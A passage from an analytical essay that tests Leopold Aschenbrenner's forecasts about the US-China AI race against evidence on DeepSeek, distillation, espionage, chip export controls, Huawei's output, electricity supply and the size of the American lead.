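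American officials and their advisers have been less careful. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee, said Chinese companies "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation in a memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The same month Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told Moolenaar's committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. R1-Zero's scores make it hard to accept that R1's reasoning came from such an attack.

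People who call distillation theft have a case. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) treats it that way in its title, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so customers there have to use false pretences to get access. But distillation differs from the theft Aschenbrenner described. He wanted to protect weights and algorithmic secrets, while a distiller gets only the kind of answers the company sells to everyone else. His remedies of vetted staff, data centres cut off from the internet and offices secured against eavesdropping would not stop a customer using a false name.

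Distillation is also less useful to a rival than a stolen method. Epoch AI argues that distillation mostly helps more companies reach a level others have already reached, whereas V3's innovations should improve even the largest models. A country that stole such innovations could combine them with more compute and take the lead, while a rival that relies on distillation needs the leader to keep selling access to its best model.

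Still, Aschenbrenner feared that the American lead would shrink, and distillation can shrink it. He was right that Chinese laboratories would take what they could from American ones, but they got most of what they are known to have taken through public access to the models. That fits Dubach's verdict that Aschenbrenner was wrong about how they would do it.

### Whether spies helped

Aschenbrenner could point to a real case of espionage. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets for Chinese firms. Ding had copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not notice at the time. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

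The case confirms that one employee could take valuable files from a leading American company. But the files were mainly about the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres, and Aschenbrenner was more worried about training methods. There is no public evidence that any of the files reached DeepSeek.

The strongest claims about espionage come from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, Harris and Harris concluded that all the leading American laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". A former OpenAI researcher told them that two security flaws, which together would have let someone copy out the weights of the company's most valuable model undetected, had gone unfixed for months. A former senior intelligence official told them that China had acquired unpublished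 Google research and given university students access to it.

Harris and Harris advise assuming that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret American laboratories have, and that it has passed them on to Chinese companies. In a footnote they say they have "no specific information" about which companies those would be. They name five large companies as likely recipients and add that smaller ones "like DeepSeek" probably received the secrets too. In another footnote they treat three of V3's techniques as DeepSeek's own work and credit them with improving its efficiency more than tenfold. So although they argue strongly that the laboratories have been infiltrated, they do not say that DeepSeek stole its best-known methods.

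Their interviews are decent evidence that security was bad, but they don't reliably show what China took, because most of the sources are anonymous and the interviewers were arguing for a secure government project.

DeepSeek is very unlikely to have stolen V3's weights from an American company, because the weights are public and that company could have recognised its own model. Stolen methods are much harder to detect, and nobody has publicly identified any in V3 or R1.

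That silence should not reassure anyone much. According to Aschenbrenner, Ding was caught only because he did other foolish things, such as promptly starting a company in China. An engineer who explains an idea over dinner leaves no trail of copied files, and researchers told Harris and Harris that some of the most valuable secrets take only ten minutes to explain. Companies that discover a theft may keep quiet because they don't want their customers to know, and intelligence agencies may do so to protect their sources.

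The lack of public proof is weak evidence that DeepSeek didn't use a stolen method. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you start with a 20% chance that it used one and that, if so, there was a 10% chance of proof becoming public by now. The lack of proof should then lower your estimate from 20% to about 18%. If thefts like this came to light 80% of the time, it would lower your estimate to about 5%.

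DeepSeek's published research explains most of its success, which is the better reason to doubt that theft does. Theft could still have saved DeepSeek some time, but those who think it was decisive have yet to name a method that DeepSeek could not have found for itself.

### Open models did not fall far behind

Aschenbrenner expected the best closed models to pull far ahead of open ones, because the leading laboratories were now making nearly all the important progress and had stopped publishing their research.

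By mid-2026 this forecast looked wrong. Edison's scorecard put DeepSeek's open-weight V4 three to six months behind the best closed models. At the rate of improvement in methods that Aschenbrenner assumed, that lag is equivalent to a 1.3 to 1.8 times difference in compute, not the 10 to 100 times he had expected. Some of Edison's readers believed the gap was several times larger than he thought, but even that could fall short of the forecast.

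One defense of the forecast is that benchmarks overstate how good open models are. Kratsios warned in his memo that distilled models can look comparable on selected tests without being as good, and a comparison of released models also leaves out any that the American companies haven't released. The other defense is that open models have kept up only by training on the outputs of closed ones. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges suggest that this is partly true.

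But distillation explains DeepSeek's part in this least well. Aschenbrenner was right that the leading American labs would stop publishing, but he didn't allow for a Chinese lab near the front that would keep publishing methods for everyone else to use. R1 had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025, and Sun thought it might have inspired, in some way, almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

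## Can China keep up under export controls and out-build the United States?

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. Engineers who can't get more chips have to use the ones they have more efficiently, and China will still have those methods when it makes its own advanced chips. Chinese companies could also get around the controls by buying chips on a black market or renting computing time in other countries.

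Amodei concluded that DeepSeek made export controls more important. He argued that when training becomes cheaper, companies train a better model for the same money, so having more chips still matters. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many, both it and the United States would have such AI, and he feared that China would put more of it to military use. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but not $100 billion.

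In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen found "some merit" in the claim that the controls had failed, because the first version had a large loophole. But he rejected the idea that DeepSeek had shown that large numbers of chips were unnecessary. DeepSeek's parent company was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed, and American companies can apply DeepSeek's published methods to far more chips. Nvidia also couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so those it didn't sell to China went mostly to American customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in July 2024 that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

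V3's methods for coping with slow connections between chips show that scarcity influenced its design. But V3's cost was close to the industry trend, so the controls probably didn't speed DeepSeek up much.

### The chips DeepSeek had

The first controls, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. American officials knew that this would stop sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. CSIS reports that they expected Chinese customers to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017, because designing a replacement normally takes years.

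Nvidia needed much less time, because its chips contain tiny electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture to switch off defective parts. It blew some of the A100's fuses to slow the chip's connections to below the limit, left its processing power intact, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, which DeepSeek says it used for V3, was a similar adaptation of the H100 that took minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023. In the year before the ban, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though some of that was for chips with other uses.

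DeepSeek may have owned better chips as well. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation: at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a weaker chip that was still legal to sell in China in January 2025. The H100 was never legal to sell there, so any H100s in China were probably smuggled, but Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the controls. V3's methods suit the H800 so well that DeepSeek probably did train at least that model on H800s, as it said.

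Amodei guessed that 50,000 such chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. If so, V3 and R1 are weak evidence of how a laboratory would fare under strict controls, because DeepSeek had not worked under them for long.

### Aschenbrenner's arithmetic was about cost

Aschenbrenner thought 7nm chips would be enough for China, and he gave his reasons in the footnotes to Situational Awareness. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, made up less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia GPU, because Nvidia's profit margin was so large. GPUs in turn made up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. For a data centre that costs $100 million:

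- The GPUs cost $50 million to $60 million, and making them costs at most $10 million to $12 million.
- If manufacturing costs three times as much, the total rises by at most $20 million to $24 million, or 20 to 24%.
- If it costs ten times as much, the total rises by at most $90 million to $108 million, which roughly doubles it.

Aschenbrenner thought China could bear even the tenfold increase "without hugely increasing datacenter costs". Doubling the datacenter bill would be a large increase, although a determined government could pay it. His claim is more plausible if only the logic circuits, which do the calculating, become more expensive. He put those at under 5% of the GPU's price, so a tenfold increase would add at most 27% to the total datacenter cost.

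Aschenbrenner's estimate that Huawei's chips were two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's has held up well. In 2026, Epoch AI compared Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, with Nvidia's B300 and found that the B300 did about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, assuming the Huawei chip costs $20,000. The two chips were about equal in memory speed per dollar.

But this reasoning depends on China being able to get as many chips as it is willing to pay for, and Aschenbrenner had left open how many it could get. He thought there was at least a very reasonable chance that China could produce chips on a large scale within a few years.

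### How many chips China can make

So far China has made too few. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026. The longer Epoch AI report behind their summary converts each company's chips into the number of H100s that would do the same work:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
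| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute, 2026 (in H100s) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Epoch AI identifies memory as the main bottleneck. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers put stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic circuits. Aschenbrenner had noticed that Huawei still relied on Western HBM, and wondered in a footnote why the United States had not restricted it. The United States imposed restrictions on HBM six months later.

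China's own HBM production is still small. Epoch AI thinks half of Huawei's chips in 2026 will use slower memory, and that about 430,000 will use Korean HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease after that, but by then Nvidia's chips should be further ahead, partly because they will have about twice as many transistors in the same area. So Huawei may be able to make useful 7nm chips at a tolerable price and still not keep up with Nvidia.

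These estimates rely on leaks, teardowns and company statements, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. Huawei's behaviour also suggests a shortage. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make.

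Satellite pictures of one Chinese site are consistent with this. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on the buildings and estimated how much power the computers could draw from how much heat those units could remove. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were inside. Three buildings were running and a fourth was nearly ready, with 286 megawatts between them. The chips already running were equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

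The estimate could be off by a lot. Cottier and Bye's 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. China could also have more sites of this size than anyone has counted, although their search found only two others likely to be as large or slightly larger. But even a site at the top of the range would leave China far from out-building the United States.

### Whether DeepSeek can manage without Nvidia

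DeepSeek has moved some of its work to Huawei chips. In December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that DeepSeek still produced most of its output on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

However, answering users is easier to move to Chinese chips than training is. It can run on many small groups of chips, while a large training run needs tens of thousands working together for weeks. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are designed for the first step of answering, when the model reads the user's prompt, because that step works with slower memory. Epoch AI also describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training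 when they can get them, and to accept a higher cost when they can't.

The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's hardware. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can train large models, and China's shortage of chips matters more than any defect in them.

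### Washington loosened the controls

How much compute China gets therefore depends heavily on what the United States lets it buy. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and in July it said they could resume. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was needed to get China to resume shipping essential materials. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The following month the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review.

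Importing H200s could matter more than anything Huawei does in the next few years. The think tank CFR calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so by Epoch AI's figures, three million would provide more than three times the compute of Huawei's output for the year. But Beijing was holding back the imports to help Huawei.

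Amodei's argument assumed well-enforced controls, and a government that trades them for minerals weakens that assumption. This doesn't vindicate Brookings, which objected that the controls would make Chinese engineers better. Selling China the chips would reduce the pressure to be efficient, but it would also give those engineers far more computing power. Because China is so short of chips, the second effect is probably much larger.

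### Electricity limits the United States more than China

Aschenbrenner was right that China can out-build the United States in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025 and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity between 2026 and 2030. OpenAI, which has warned Washington of an "electron gap", says China added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States added 51. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would draw 100 gigawatts, which is about four months of China's planned additions or two years of American additions at the 2024 rate.

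Those figures make China's position look somewhat better than it is. China wants two-thirds of the new capacity to be renewable, and a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of gas turbines. Even so, David Fishman, who tracks China's energy industry, told Fortune (2025) that the supply of electricity for AI isn't even in question there.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest limit on American compute. Yew and Wen cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that a transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years to build, and waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to the data centres.

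Voters have added to the delays. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, expects developers to move to worse locations and wait longer for power, making AI more expensive. This would hurt the United States, but much less than a halt to construction would.

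Four researchers at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", in an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Their argument makes economic sense. If chips make up more than half the cost of a data centre, leaving them idle is very expensive, so a company can afford to pay far above the normal price for electricity or build its own generators. But buyers of large gas turbines also wait years for delivery. Even so, Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre by power capacity had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

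Comparing data centres is more informative than comparing power stations. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in the United States by the end of 2026 and just over 24 in China. The Chinese figure is uncertain, because published estimates differ by a factor of 15. If it is roughly right, China has less than half the data centre capacity of the United States, despite having 2.4 times the electricity. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

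Power may well be the main limit for American companies, which can buy the chips they need, but Chinese companies run out of chips before they run out of power. China's spare electricity would become a large advantage if the country solved its chip problem, which Epoch AI doesn't expect this decade, or if the United States sold it enough chips.

### How many months the United States is ahead

In January 2025 Amodei estimated that V3 trailed American models by 7 to 10 months. He was an executive judging a competitor, partly from his company's private tests. He also thought Anthropic's older model was still much better at real-world coding. In June 2026 Edison estimated that Chinese models that anyone can download were three to six months behind. That November Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the lead of American laboratories at six to nine months. These figures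 are imprecise, but they do not suggest that the lead grew much in nearly two years.

Wang also estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had argued that this kind of advantage would matter more than how the two countries' models compare, because a country with more chips can use AI throughout its economy. Even if the models were equally good, the country with more chips could run many more copies.

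A sevenfold advantage sounds as though it should produce a lead of more than six to nine months, but it doesn't if the field is moving fast enough. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates that better methods improve AI threefold a year and that growing compute adds another factor of 4.6, for a combined 13.8. If both countries have equally good methods, the American lead is the time the leader takes to improve by a factor of seven:

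ln 7 / ln 13.8 ≈ 0.74 years, or about nine months.

That is the top of Wang's range. The calculation is rough, because no lab puts a whole country's compute into one model and the growth rates date from early 2025. But it suggests that compute could account for the whole American lead, which fits Greenblatt's view that compute matters most. It also suggests Chinese labs are not far behind on methods, whether through their own research, published work or distillation.

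On the same assumptions, if China had a twenty-fifth of America's compute, the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, the American lead would be about 15 months. The two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted would require an advantage of about 190 times (13.8 squared) in compute and methods combined.
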